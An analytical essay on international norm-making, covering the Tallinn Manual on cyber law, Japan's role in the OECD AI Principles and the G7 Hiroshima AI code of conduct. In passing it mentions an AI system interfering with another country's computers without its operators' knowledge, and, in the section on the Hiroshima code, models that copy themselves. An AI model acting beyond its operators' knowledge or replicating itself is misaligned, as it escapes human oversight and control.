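In 2007 hostile cyber operations, mostly from Russian territory, hit Estonia, a NATO member since 2004. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, recall that government lawyers could not readily say whether Russia had unlawfully used force, or whether the operations amounted to an "armed attack", which would have allowed NATO's members to defend Estonia together. The 2008 war between Russia and Georgia raised similar questions about cyber operations during armed conflict. In 2009 the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), which had opened in Tallinn a year earlier, started a project to answer them.

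The Centre is outside NATO's chain of command, although NATO accredits it. A group of "sponsoring nations" funds and staffs it. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, the Centre "facilitated and led" the drafting of the 2017 edition, but the text represents only the views of its authors. The experts, including those who worked for governments, took part in a personal capacity, so no government had to approve the result.

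The Manual is therefore not a NATO text. NATO has its own doctrine for cyberspace operations, which the allies released in 2020 (Lieber Institute, *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions*, 2020).

But NATO had some influence on the Manual. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, one of NATO's two top commands, the Centre exists partly to help the alliance with legal questions. The Centre chose the subject after an attack on a NATO member. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, was a professor at the US Naval War College when the 2017 edition came out. Most of the experts behind the 2013 edition came from NATO countries, and none came from Russia or China.

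### How they wrote it

The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) took twenty experts three years. It has 95 short rules, each followed by a commentary that gives the legal basis and records where the experts disagreed. Every expert had to accept a rule before it went in. NATO, US Cyber Command and the International Committee of the Red Cross sent observers, who joined the discussions but had no vote.

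The experts could reach unanimity because they agreed on generally worded rules and left the disputed details to the commentary. Rule 4 of the 2017 edition, for example, forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Experts who thought almost any break-in was a violation could accept this, and so could those who thought only physical damage counted.

Because every expert could block a rule, the choice of experts largely determined which rules were possible. Selection also mattered for a manual on military operations in space. The group that set out to write it split into two rival projects when some members, including Schmitt, decided that others were not objective enough.

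| | 2013 edition | 2017 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20 | 19 |
| Rules | 95 | 154 |
| Subject | The use of force, self-defence and armed conflict | The same, plus everyday operations in peacetime |
| Outside views | Observers from three organisations | Also consultations with over 50 states and international organisations |

According to *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* (2017), the Centre kept the project's leaders for the 2017 edition but brought in almost entirely new legal experts, because the wider subject called for specialists in areas such as diplomatic law, space law and human rights. The new group included a legal scholar from China.

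The Dutch foreign ministry arranged the consultations with states. In April 2015 its minister opened a meeting in The Hague at which Schmitt discussed the draft with legal advisers from 35 countries, as the University of Exeter's *Mike Schmitt Update on Progress of the Tallinn 2.0 Project* reports. The project's leaders often changed the text in response to governments' comments, though the experts kept control of it. Such consultation is an easy way to win goodwill, but a government can improve a draft without accepting it, so commenting commits it to very little.

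A third edition is in preparation. In 2021 CCDCOE asked outside experts to suggest how the rules should change "in the light of emerging State practice". By June 2025 two scholars had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025). Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, a biography of one of the two general editors, calls the project "ongoing". Experts wrote the first edition when hardly any government had taken a position, but those working on the third have to keep up with the positions governments are taking.

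### What an expert manual is worth in law

Lawyers wrote such manuals long before the Tallinn Manual. In 1880 the Institut de Droit International, an association of scholars, published a manual on the laws of land war. Its rules became binding only after a treaty conference in 1899, where states adopted the Hague Convention and attached regulations strongly influenced by the manual. The Nuremberg tribunal later treated those regulations as customary law.

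The statute of the International Court of Justice lists the writings of leading scholars as a "subsidiary means" of determining what the law is. A court may therefore use an expert manual as evidence of a rule, but it cannot treat the manual as creating one. Governments sometimes give these manuals more weight in practice. The British and Canadian military manuals, for example, rely heavily on the San Remo Manual, a 1995 expert text on war at sea.

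Schmitt has described the Tallinn Manual as a restatement that makes no law. In *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* (2019), the Dutch legal scholar Lianne Boer argues that a manual has to make this claim, because a government lawyer advising a minister wants to know what the law is now and has little use for a proposal. The experts tied each edition to a date, such as June 2016 for the second. If a state later acts contrary to the manual, they can answer that the law has changed since then, or point to a passage in the commentary that allows for the state's view.

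Boer's argument also affects how much we can infer when a government cites the Manual. If the commentary contains every reasonable opinion, a government can nearly always find its own view there, and may cite the Manual without having changed its mind.

### Whose rule on the use of force?

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another. The 2013 group wrote a rule that applied the Charter's wording to cyber operations, and the 2017 group kept it word for word. They relied partly on a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice that the ban covers any use of force, whatever the weapon. The UN expert groups on information security, which included Russia and China, came to the same conclusion. Almost any competent group would have written this rule, so the Centre had almost no influence on its content.

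The choice of Michael Schmitt as director seems to have influenced the threshold for a use of force more than the choice of convener did. A missile strike is obviously a use of force, but it is less obvious when malicious code is. The experts decided that a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. They also listed factors to weigh, including how severe, immediate and direct the harm is. Schmitt had proposed most of those factors in a law journal in 1999, a decade before the project began. The US Naval War College held a conference on the subject the same year, and Schmitt co-edited the resulting book. If the College had convened the experts instead of the Centre, the test would probably have been much the same.

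Critics objected that the experts had treated the practice of NATO members as the law of the whole world. The experts did draw on the military manuals of Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, all NATO members. In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, the Israeli legal scholars Efrony and Shany (2018) reported that the rules had been challenged as "non-reflective of the views held by all states".

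Schmitt and Pakkam reply that every state that has addressed the use-of-force threshold also looks at consequences. The Netherlands and Germany both hold that an operation's effects matter, not the means used. No state has denied that a cyber operation causing substantial harm to people or extensive damage to property is a use of force. The reply is good as far as it goes, though Schmitt directed the project. It covers only states that have published a view, most of them rich and Western, and the silence of the others doesn't show that they agree.

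A stronger reply is that the experts contradicted the United States, the alliance's most powerful member. The United States does not accept that an armed attack has to be graver than a use of force, but the experts followed the International Court of Justice in holding that it does. Most European allies agree with the Court, so this suggests only that the Manual isn't an American text, and it could still be a Western one.

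The criticism is more convincing for the rules on armed conflict. In the UN talks on information security, China and Russia have both stressed that states do not agree on how international humanitarian law, which protects people in war, applies in cyberspace (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026, *International law*). Russia and its supporters also want new binding rules, whereas the experts set out to show how far existing law already applies. If the Russian and Chinese governments had each held a veto over the Manual, the rules on armed conflict would probably have been much shorter. The Centre therefore affected the content most by leaving governments out.

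### Eleven cyber operations

Efrony and Shany studied eleven cyber operations that took place after the 2013 edition appeared, to see whether the governments involved had referred to their legal rights and duties as the experts described them. They could not tell whether states were ready to accept the rules. Some governments cared much more than others about legal certainty in cyberspace, and many treated using international law as optional, often responding outside it. Efrony and Shany thought that a growing need to respond jointly to attacks might make governments more favourable to the rules.

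This is better evidence than a count of citations because it concerns what governments did under pressure. But a government may keep quiet about the law for reasons unrelated to the Manual. Accusing another state of breaking a particular rule invites requests for proof that may expose intelligence sources, and it limits what the accuser can later do to others.

Boer objects that the study leaves out operations from before 2013. If the Manual only restated existing law, those operations would have been just as relevant, and excluding them amounts to treating the book as a new set of rules. That is a fair point about the law, but starting in 2013 makes sense for measuring a convener's influence. The study does lack a comparison with earlier years, so it can show that governments rarely argued in the experts' terms, but not whether they did so more than they would have without the book.

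The study also stops in 2018, just before governments began to publish their views in earnest.

### Is sovereignty a rule?

Every state accepts that sovereignty matters in cyberspace. The dispute is over whether a state can break the law merely by violating another's sovereignty.

Suppose Aldia's intelligence service breaks into a Borvian port's computers and shuts them down for a day, without hurting anyone or damaging anything. If sovereignty is a binding rule, Aldia has probably broken it. Borvia may then take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a wronged state may use to make the other state comply with the law. For example, it could suspend a shipping treaty with Aldia. If sovereignty is only a principle behind other rules, Borvia has to show that Aldia broke one of those rules, such as the ban on coercive interference in a state's internal affairs. If it can't, it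 may respond only in ways that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats.

The experts sided with the binding rule, which an operation can break by infringing a state's territorial integrity or by interfering with functions that only governments perform, such as holding elections.

Britain rejected this in May 2018, a year after the second edition came out. Its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in a speech that sovereignty was fundamental but did not, in Britain's view, separately ban cyber operations. Britain probably took this position partly because it carries out such operations itself, and a strict rule would make more of them unlawful.

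The United States has been less definite. In *International Law and Cyberspace*, Visek (2025), a former acting legal adviser at the State Department, recounts an earlier adviser's view that state practice and opinio juris would settle when a cyber operation violates sovereignty.

Most governments that have stated a view since then have accepted that sovereignty is a rule. Canada's 2022 position, in CCDCOE's online collection, is that territorial sovereignty "is a rule under international law". Most NATO members treat sovereignty as a rule whose breach has legal consequences, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a 2026 paper by two CCDCOE researchers. The United Kingdom does not, and its view has some American support.

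The governments that accept the rule do not agree on what it forbids. Most NATO allies would treat an operation as a violation if it caused substantial harm on another state's territory but not if its effects were negligible, and they judge the cases in between individually. Brazil goes further and counts the interception of telecommunications as a violation, although the experts had concluded that spying does not in itself break international law. In 2024 the African Union adopted a common position that any unauthorised access to computers on another state's territory is unlawful, however slight the effects.

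It is hard to say how much of this acceptance the Manual produced. The UN expert group of 2013 had already recognised that sovereignty applies to states' use of computers. Weaker states also have an interest in a rule that protects them from stronger ones. Brazil and the African Union hold stricter views than the experts did, so they can't simply have copied the Manual. The Manual probably contributed by turning a general principle into a yes-or-no question. Once Rule 4 was in print and Britain had rejected it, any government that published a position had to accept or reject the rule.

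In October 2026, *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state*, published on EJIL: Talk!, still described the debate as "lingering". Tsvetelina van Benthem assumed in it that the rule exists and used the experts' two grounds to ask whether a state breaks the rule if its AI system interferes with another country's computers without the knowledge of the system's operators. The experts did not have that problem in mind in 2017, but their framework was the natural place to start.

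### Thirty-seven national positions

Only 37 states, or 19% of the UN's members, had published a national position on international law in cyberspace by October 2026, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). Most of them are in the global north. The number is rising slowly. The Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database, held the views of 35 states in 2025.

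NATO members are heavily overrepresented. At the start of 2026, 27 of the 32 allies (84%) were on record in some form. Seventeen had published their own positions, and another ten were covered only by a declaration the EU adopted in November 2024. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had neither.

Adding the EU's declaration and the African Union's position, which covers 55 members, brings the total to about half the world's states. But a joint text requires little of each government, and it is weaker evidence of what that government believes than a position written by its own lawyers.

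Even national positions have uncertain legal weight. Kubo Mačák of the University of Exeter, who discussed them with officials from almost 50 countries, found that they can help to interpret treaties and identify customary law, but that exactly how much they count is unclear. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports his advice that governments should state what legal significance they intend their positions to have.

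### What the director says about influence

Schmitt gives his own explanation of the Manual's success in a post for the Lieber Institute, a research institute at the US Military Academy. The post is part of the institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict). Schmitt directed the project, so he has an interest in finding that it worked, but his account is candid and detailed.

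He thinks a manual can lead states to acknowledge that a rule exists, and his main example is sovereignty. It can also affect how they understand a rule they already accept, which he considers the most common kind of influence. Finally, it can draw attention to a question nobody had noticed and suggest a new reading that keeps an old rule useful. The Manual's experts were the first to draw much attention to whether data counts as an "object". If it does, the ban on attacking civilian objects protects civilian records from deletion. Several NATO members still think the question needs more work.

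Schmitt puts timing first among the reasons for the Tallinn Manual's success. When the experts started, there was almost no serious scholarship on the subject, and governments urgently wanted guidance. This supports the idea of a first-mover advantage, but only where no one else already has a text. Russia's draft cybercrime treaty lacked that advantage because the Budapest Convention already existed.

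He also credits the commentary, because governments "seldom felt boxed in" by a book that recorded minority views. Recording those views made the Manual easy to adopt, but it also meant that adoption committed governments to less.

The Netherlands then paid for week-long courses on the Manual for officials around the world. The teachers, at first drawn from the expert group, set out the possible readings without promoting any of them and let each government choose according to its interests. Canada, Singapore and Australia now also help with such training. Danish and French military manuals cite the 2017 edition, and the Dutch foreign ministry has referred to it repeatedly.

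Schmitt nevertheless insists that only states can make international law or interpret it with authority. In a lecture that Boer quotes, he predicted that states would reject some of the Manual's rules. If a cyber operation massively disrupted American life without causing damage or injury, he was sure the United States would call it an armed attack, whatever the experts had written. Many NATO allies have moved in that direction and now say they would consider severe non-physical harm, including economic harm, when deciding whether an operation is a use of force.

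### Members that answer differently

The Manual gives little support to the fourth premise, that a rule keeps its initiator's meaning, because even members of NATO reject some of the experts' answers:

| Question | The experts' answer in 2017 | NATO members that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Can a cyber operation be unlawful just because it violates sovereignty? | Yes | United Kingdom, with some support from the United States |
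| Does a state have a binding duty to act against harmful operations launched from its territory? | Yes | United Kingdom, United States |
| Must an armed attack be graver than a use of force? | Yes | United States |
| May a state that was not itself harmed take countermeasures? | No | Estonia, Poland |

Estonia's case is the most awkward because it hosts the Centre. In 2019 its president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued at the Centre's annual conference that states should be able to take countermeasures in support of a victim. François Delerue, a scholar of cyber law, counts only six countries that clearly support some form of such countermeasures: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Estonia was free to reject the Manual's text, but it has not persuaded many other states to do so.

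The Centre still influences which questions governments address. Governments now address the four questions in the table when they write a national position, and the Centre helps them write it. With the University of Exeter, Estonia and Japan, it produced the *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities* (2025). It is also one of six partners in the Cyber Law Toolkit, which sorts governments' views by topic. The University of Exeter's *Award-winning cyber law resource has 2025 update* lists the US Naval War College and China's Wuhan University among the other partners. Even a government that disagrees with every answer in the Manual will usually organise its reply around the topics the experts chose.

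The Centre gained this kind of influence without a vote or a treaty, but the influence does not extend to the answers. Mačák suggests that the International Law Commission or an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice could clarify the legal weight of national positions. If the Court ever ruled on sovereignty in cyberspace, it could consult the Manual as the work of scholars, but it would have to give more weight to what states had said and done, including states that had never sent anyone to Tallinn.

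## Choosing the forum: Japan and the OECD AI Principles

Unlike NATO's cyber defence centre, which kept control of its manual, Japan handed its project to the OECD, an organisation made up mostly of rich democracies. In April 2016 the Japanese government proposed international principles for developing AI and wanted the OECD to help work them out. Three years later the OECD adopted the first AI principles that governments had agreed on, and the EU has since put the OECD's definition of an AI system into its AI law. Japan started this process, but its influence on the text is much harder to identify.

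### A one-page handout in Takamatsu

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2016. Its communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, chaired a meeting of technology ministers in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April, the G7's first such meeting in 21 years. She gave the other ministers a one-page document from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which listed eight principles for research on AI systems connected to networks. The ministry wanted an international guideline and suggested looking to the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security.

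At the closing press conference, Takaichi said that the G7 should lead the work together with the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) and other organisations. The ministry's transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), also records the British minister, Ed Vaizey, offering to help refine the principles. An OECD director, Andrew Wyckoff, attended the meeting as an observer.

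It is less clear what the other governments agreed to. Takaichi said after the first day that she was "generally supported" in calling for further discussion, The Japan Times reported. Tsuchiya (2018), a ministry official, went further in *Towards AI Network Society* and wrote that the participating countries had agreed to the proposal. But the ministry's *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016) uses "we agreed" for several other items and only "Japan proposed" for this one. In any case, the proposal was easy to support because Takaichi had asked only for discussion of a non-regulatory, non-binding framework.

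### Three years of drafting

Japan continued to supply texts, and in July 2017 an expert panel advising the ministry published draft guidelines for AI developers. The draft added a ninth principle, collaboration, which asked developers to make their systems work with one another. That September, G7 ministers in Turin adopted a shared vision of "human-centric" AI and credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate. A month later, the ministry and the OECD jointly held an AI conference in Paris.

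In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy decided to form an expert group to do preparatory work for a recommendation. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The OECD's *List of participants in the OECD Expert Group on AI (AIGO)* names 55 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the group and the committee that formed it.

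Two subgroups handled the technical questions:

- Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecommunications regulator, and Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian researcher, moderated the subgroup on what AI is. The group's final paper contains a common description of an AI system.
- Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of INRIA, a French research institute, moderated the subgroup on the life cycle of an AI system. The paper sets out its stages, from design and data collection to operation.

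Japan had two members, both professors, and neither moderated a subgroup. An official from Takaichi's old ministry contributed without being a member. At least ten members worked for the US government or for American companies, universities and campaign groups.

A Japanese government timeline published by JPNIC (2025), which manages internet addresses in Japan, shows three Japanese documents as "input" to the expert group: the 2017 draft, a 2018 draft for users of AI, and the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. The last dates from March 2019, a month after the group's final meeting, so it can hardly have influenced the experts unless they saw an earlier draft.

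The OECD reviewed the experts' proposals and developed them further into the final text, according to *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two members in the expert group. The committee approved a draft in mid-March, and 42 countries adopted it on 22 May 2019. The OECD does not name a penholder in the history of the text published with its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but the organisation expects governments that join a recommendation to do their best to follow it.

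### What became of the eight principles

The first part of the recommendation has five principles for everyone involved with AI. The second has five recommendations to governments.

| Japan's principle in 2016 | Where it went in the OECD's text of 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency: people can explain and verify what the system does | Transparency and explainability | Kept and widened |
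| User assistance: the system helps users and gives them choices | No clear counterpart | Dropped |
| Controllability: humans can control the system | "Capacity for human determination", as an example of a safeguard | Reduced to an example |
| Security: the system is robust and dependable | Robustness, security and safety | Merged |
| Safety: the system does not endanger lives or bodies | Robustness, security and safety | Merged |
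| Privacy: the system respects the privacy of users and others | Human-centred values and fairness | Merged |
| Ethics: developers respect human dignity and autonomy | Human-centred values and fairness | Merged |
| Accountability: developers answer to users and others | Accountability | Kept, and extended to anyone running an AI system |

Six of the handout's eight ideas appear in the OECD's five principles, but the two texts have no run of five words in common, so measured text reuse is zero. The same measure understated the borrowing in Article 32 of the Budapest Convention, where the clauses matched in meaning. Similar meaning is weaker evidence of borrowing here, because almost anyone writing about AI would mention privacy and safety, while few people would have separately thought of the two specific exceptions in Article 32.

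The additions are easier to trace, though several groups claim them. The OECD's first principle, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, has no counterpart in the handout. The OECD had already used the phrase "inclusive growth" in a declaration on small businesses, and the Turin ministers had also linked AI to economic growth and social well-being. The OECD text also refers to fairness, human rights, democratic values and labour rights. Trade unions had two members in the expert group and would probably have asked for the reference to labour rights. *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, describes civil society as having had a key role.

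The five recommendations to governments, which include investing in research, removing obstacles to innovation and preparing workers for change, resemble American policy. Fiona Alexander, a US Commerce Department official who had sat in the expert group, noted that the text aligned with President Trump's executive order on AI (Alexander (2019), in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*). Crowell & Moring's *The U.S. Announces Endorsement of OECD's Principles for Responsible AI* also notes the resemblance. The order came out in February 2019, when the experts were finishing their work, so the most likely explanation is that American officials were promoting the same ideas in both places.

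Just before the OECD adopted the principles, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said in a speech, reproduced on the website LittleSis, that the United States had worked with its partners to "draft the principles". USCIB (2019), an American business association, said its members had also contributed directly, and it praised the principles for not being prescriptive.

### Everyone was writing principles

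The obvious objection to Japan's claim is that the OECD would have arrived at much the same principles without Japan. By May 2019 an EU expert group had published ethics guidelines, the White House had issued its order, campaigners had drawn up principles of their own, and UNESCO and the Council of Europe were working on AI. The OECD had held a forum on AI in 2016 and had decades of experience with privacy guidelines.

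This objection is convincing on content. Takaichi's handout is about three years older than the EU guidelines, but being early with ideas that others would soon have had anyway does not amount to influence over content. Japanese officials claim more than that. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025) contains a remark by Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who chaired the OECD's digital committee, that the 2016 proposal "led to" the principles.

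The proposal may well have affected when the OECD acted. Jerry Sheehan, an OECD director, told the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT that the organisation's work on AI began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan", which let it start on the recommendation. He was being polite to a Japanese audience, but he was also sharing credit that his own organisation could have claimed, so his account is stronger evidence than Iida's.

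The choice of forum had larger consequences. If the OECD had not acted, the first intergovernmental text on AI might have come from UNESCO, the Council of Europe, or the international AI panel that France and Canada announced in December 2018. The Council of Europe went on to write a binding treaty. The OECD, which does not include China, can also adopt binding decisions but usually issues recommendations. By taking AI to the OECD, Japan made a non-binding text likely without having to win a debate over whether it should be binding.

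The United States liked the OECD for similar reasons. Alexander wrote that OECD members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation, and that the United States could continue to promote a "pro-innovation agenda" there. The Trump administration had little interest in regulation, so it might have been much less willing to cooperate in an organisation that was likely to produce a treaty.

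### The G20 version, 18 days later

Japan also held the G20 presidency in 2019. Trade and digital economy ministers from every member, including China, met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. According to *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a report for the Japanese institute JIPDEC, Japan's government put its own *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* to the G20. The seven principles include education, fair competition and innovation (Digital Watch, *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*).

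The ministers chose the OECD's text instead. The annex they adopted, the G20 (2019) *AI Principles*, repeats both parts of the OECD recommendation word for word apart from American spelling. But the commitment is much weaker. The G20 only "supports" the five principles and "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments. States at the Copenhagen climate summit had also "taken note of" a deal they had not accepted. The ministers also left out the OECD's definitions and its arrangements for monitoring.

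China therefore accepted wording under which those who build and run AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". It conceded little, since the ministers called the principles non-binding and nobody was going to check how each government interpreted the words. Non-members would only take note of the recommendations to governments, which look more harmless, perhaps because one of them is that governments should work together in the OECD.

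Japan's G20 presidency helped extend the principles to six countries that had not joined the OECD's recommendation: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, though Russia had sent two members to the OECD's expert group. Japan also got some of its own vocabulary into the accompanying G20 (2019) ministerial statement, in which ministers shared the notion of a "human-centered future society" and mentioned Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name for it.

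The G20 has no permanent staff to look after the AI principles. Its leaders reaffirmed them in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025). Under the American presidency in September 2026, the G20 innovation ministers merely acknowledged them as part of the group's previous work and adopted new "Carolina Principles", which favour existing rules for each sector over new regulation. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* described the message as a call to avoid rules that would hinder innovation.

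### A definition that became law

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". By 2023 this definition looked dated, because a poem written by a chatbot is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision, and nobody has given the system an explicit objective for it.

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. Under the new wording, a system's objectives can be "explicit or implicit", it "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, and those outputs can include "content". Officials also changed "real" environments to "physical" ones, partly to match other international texts, and added that some systems continue to adapt after release.

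The secretariat managed much of this work. Audrey Plonk, who headed the OECD division responsible for AI, chaired a 6 October workshop on the definition, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Second informal workshop of AIGO small group* (2023). The committee approved the new wording ten days later.

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty adopted the revised definition of AI, according to the OECD's (2024) review of how governments had used the recommendation. A definition decides which products a law covers, so this part of the text now has legal force that the principles lack. Takaichi's handout did not define AI, so the most consequential part of the text cannot have come from it.

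The OECD's other evidence of influence is weaker. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 countries that had joined the recommendation had a national AI strategy, and most of these strategies covered similar themes. But governments would surely have written strategies about research and skills anyway. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had built on the principles. Formal membership had reached 46 countries two years after adoption, according to the OECD (2022), and was still 46 at the end of 2023.

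### The 2024 update and the return of human control

In May 2024 ministers revised the principles. They added language on false information amplified by AI, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and moved risk management to the principle on accountability.

The current OECD text adds a call for mechanisms that let people override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This addition made controllability, which the drafters had reduced to an example in 2019, a separate requirement. It resembles the Takamatsu handout of 2016, but other sources are more likely. Generative AI had made the risk more pressing, and the revised text also refers to "human agency and oversight", which resembles the EU guidelines of April 2019.

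A clearer trace of Japanese priorities is the new emphasis on "interoperable" rules, meaning national rules that differ but work together. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, identifies interoperability as a main aim of Japan's AI diplomacy. Japan was also well placed to influence the revision by then. Iida was chairing the OECD's digital committee by June 2024, according to his slides (Iida 2024, *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*), and a Japanese deputy secretary-general, Yoshiki Takeuchi, had announced the revision in Tokyo (Asia News Network, *OECD set to revise principles on AI in 2024*). Still, many governments and companies wanted interoperable rules, to avoid having to comply with dozens of incompatible ones.

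### Americans in charge of the guidance

Principles this general mean little until someone explains how to apply them. In 2020 the OECD gave that job to a network of more than 70 experts, who advised the committee. Adam Murray of the US State Department, the network's first chair, called the adoption of the principles "the easy part" in *The OECD Network of Experts on AI* (Murray, 2020).

The network had three working groups: one to classify AI systems, one to write guidance on the principles, and one to write guidance on the recommendations to governments. Six of the eight moderators came from the US government or from American universities and companies, including Georgetown, Stanford, OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM. The other two were Hungarian and Slovenian, and none was Japanese. The US standards agency NIST later used the OECD's classification in its own framework for managing AI risks.

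This gave Americans a strong position in interpreting the text during its first year. They never had exclusive control, because the network only advised the committee. The committee, where every member has a seat, made the decisions. In 2022 it set up a formal working party on AI, which now maintains the text.

### Dividing the credit

The OECD's secretariat and the committee it serves seem to have the most lasting influence. They turned loose ideas into a text, and they update the definition of an AI system and collect reports from governments. The secretariat's influence is hard to separate from that of the member states, which must approve every change, but the secretariat has remained while ministers and experts have changed.

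The United States can claim credit for much of the recommendations to governments and the early guidance. It is unknown how much of this other delegations opposed, because neither the drafts nor the delegations' positions are public. Korea chaired both bodies, so it can plausibly claim to have steered the talks, as a Korean speaker did at an OECD meeting in 2021, but no clause stands out as Korean.

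Japan's claim to influence is that it helped bring AI to the OECD early and put the resulting principles before the G20 within weeks. It had little influence on their content, contributing at most a few ideas that other drafters would probably have included anyway.

Japan may not have wanted much more. Ichikawa argues that its government knows it cannot set standards through market power, as the United States does, or promote them worldwide, as the EU does, so it tries to get a few core principles agreed internationally and leaves the detailed rules to others. By Ichikawa's count, governance took up 65% of the sentences in the EU's 2020 AI white paper and 2.5% in Japan's 2022 AI strategy. Japan had so few rules of its own that it had little wording to defend.

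Handing the idea to the OECD had practical benefits for Japan. If the principles had stayed in the G7, each new presidency could have moved on to its own text, as the American presidency of the G20 did with the Carolina Principles. At the OECD they have a staff and a review cycle, with the next report due by 2029. Japan could also use the OECD for its next initiative, the G7's Hiroshima code, whose reporting system the OECD now runs. Japan gained a centre in Tokyo that supports the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that merged its work with the OECD's in 2024.

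Russia, too, took its cybercrime proposal to a permanent organisation and lost control of the draft. But Russia wanted particular offences that other states opposed, and its proposal had to compete with a treaty already in use. Japan asked for a discussion that nobody opposed, on a subject where governments had not yet agreed on a text. The OECD's principles also influenced Japan. When Japan passed its AI law in 2025, Iida said that the law contained many reflections of the principles.

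## The Hiroshima Process: how far a G7 presidency carries

Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023, seven years after the Takamatsu meeting and a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This time it kept the negotiations inside the G7, and by the end of October the members had agreed on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 has no permanent staff, and its presidency passes to another member every January, so any influence Japan gained as chair had to last under governments with their own priorities.

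### From Takasaki to the code

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki at the end of April 2023, and the leaders met in Hiroshima three weeks later. Teramura and Iida (2025) record in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* that the leaders told their ministers to set up the process and to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The leaders suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. Iida chaired the G7 working group.

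In the G7 (2023) statement of 30 October, the leaders welcomed two soft-law texts. The *Guiding Principles* are eleven short instructions to organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code of conduct repeats them as actions and adds detail to each. In December the ministers extended the principles to everyone who builds or uses AI and added a twelfth, on digital literacy and sharing information about risks.

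All five original topics appear in these texts, but the code's most specific passages cover subjects the leaders had not listed in May, such as help with making biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Most of that material was already in an American document.

### Eight American commitments and eleven actions

In July 2023, between the G7 summit and the code, the White House published *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which set out eight voluntary commitments by leading AI companies. All eight have a counterpart in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

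| Action in the G7 code | Matching American commitment | Other likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| Test for risks and reduce them throughout development | Testing by insiders and outside experts who try to make the system misbehave | OECD, EU |
| Find and fix weaknesses after release | Bounties and prizes for people who report flaws | |
| Publish what systems can and can't do | The same | EU |
| Share information about risks and incidents | The same, without a duty to report incidents | |
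| Publish risk-management policies | None | OECD, EU |
| Secure models against theft | The same | |
| Help users to identify AI-generated content | The same | |
| Prioritise research on risks | The same | |
| Work on the world's greatest challenges | The same | OECD |
| Develop and adopt international technical standards | Mentioned under other commitments | OECD, Japan |
| Protect personal data and intellectual property | Privacy only, under research | The G7's list of May 2023, EU |

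The borrowing extends to the wording. Of the 39 words in the code's clause on hacking, 37 are in runs of five or more that also occur in the American text. The drafters added "Offensive" before "cyber capabilities" and changed "aid" to "enable". A clause on detecting insiders who might steal a model repeats 20 consecutive words from the American text. The code also refers to "organizations making these commitments", although it is only guidance, which organizations are not asked to sign. The phrase fits the American text, in which companies were making commitments.

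American officials had prepared for this. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration had consulted 20 governments, including Japan's, and wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the G7 process. The administration also promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. Inflection AI, one of the companies that had made the commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the July commitments and ensured that they would operate globally.

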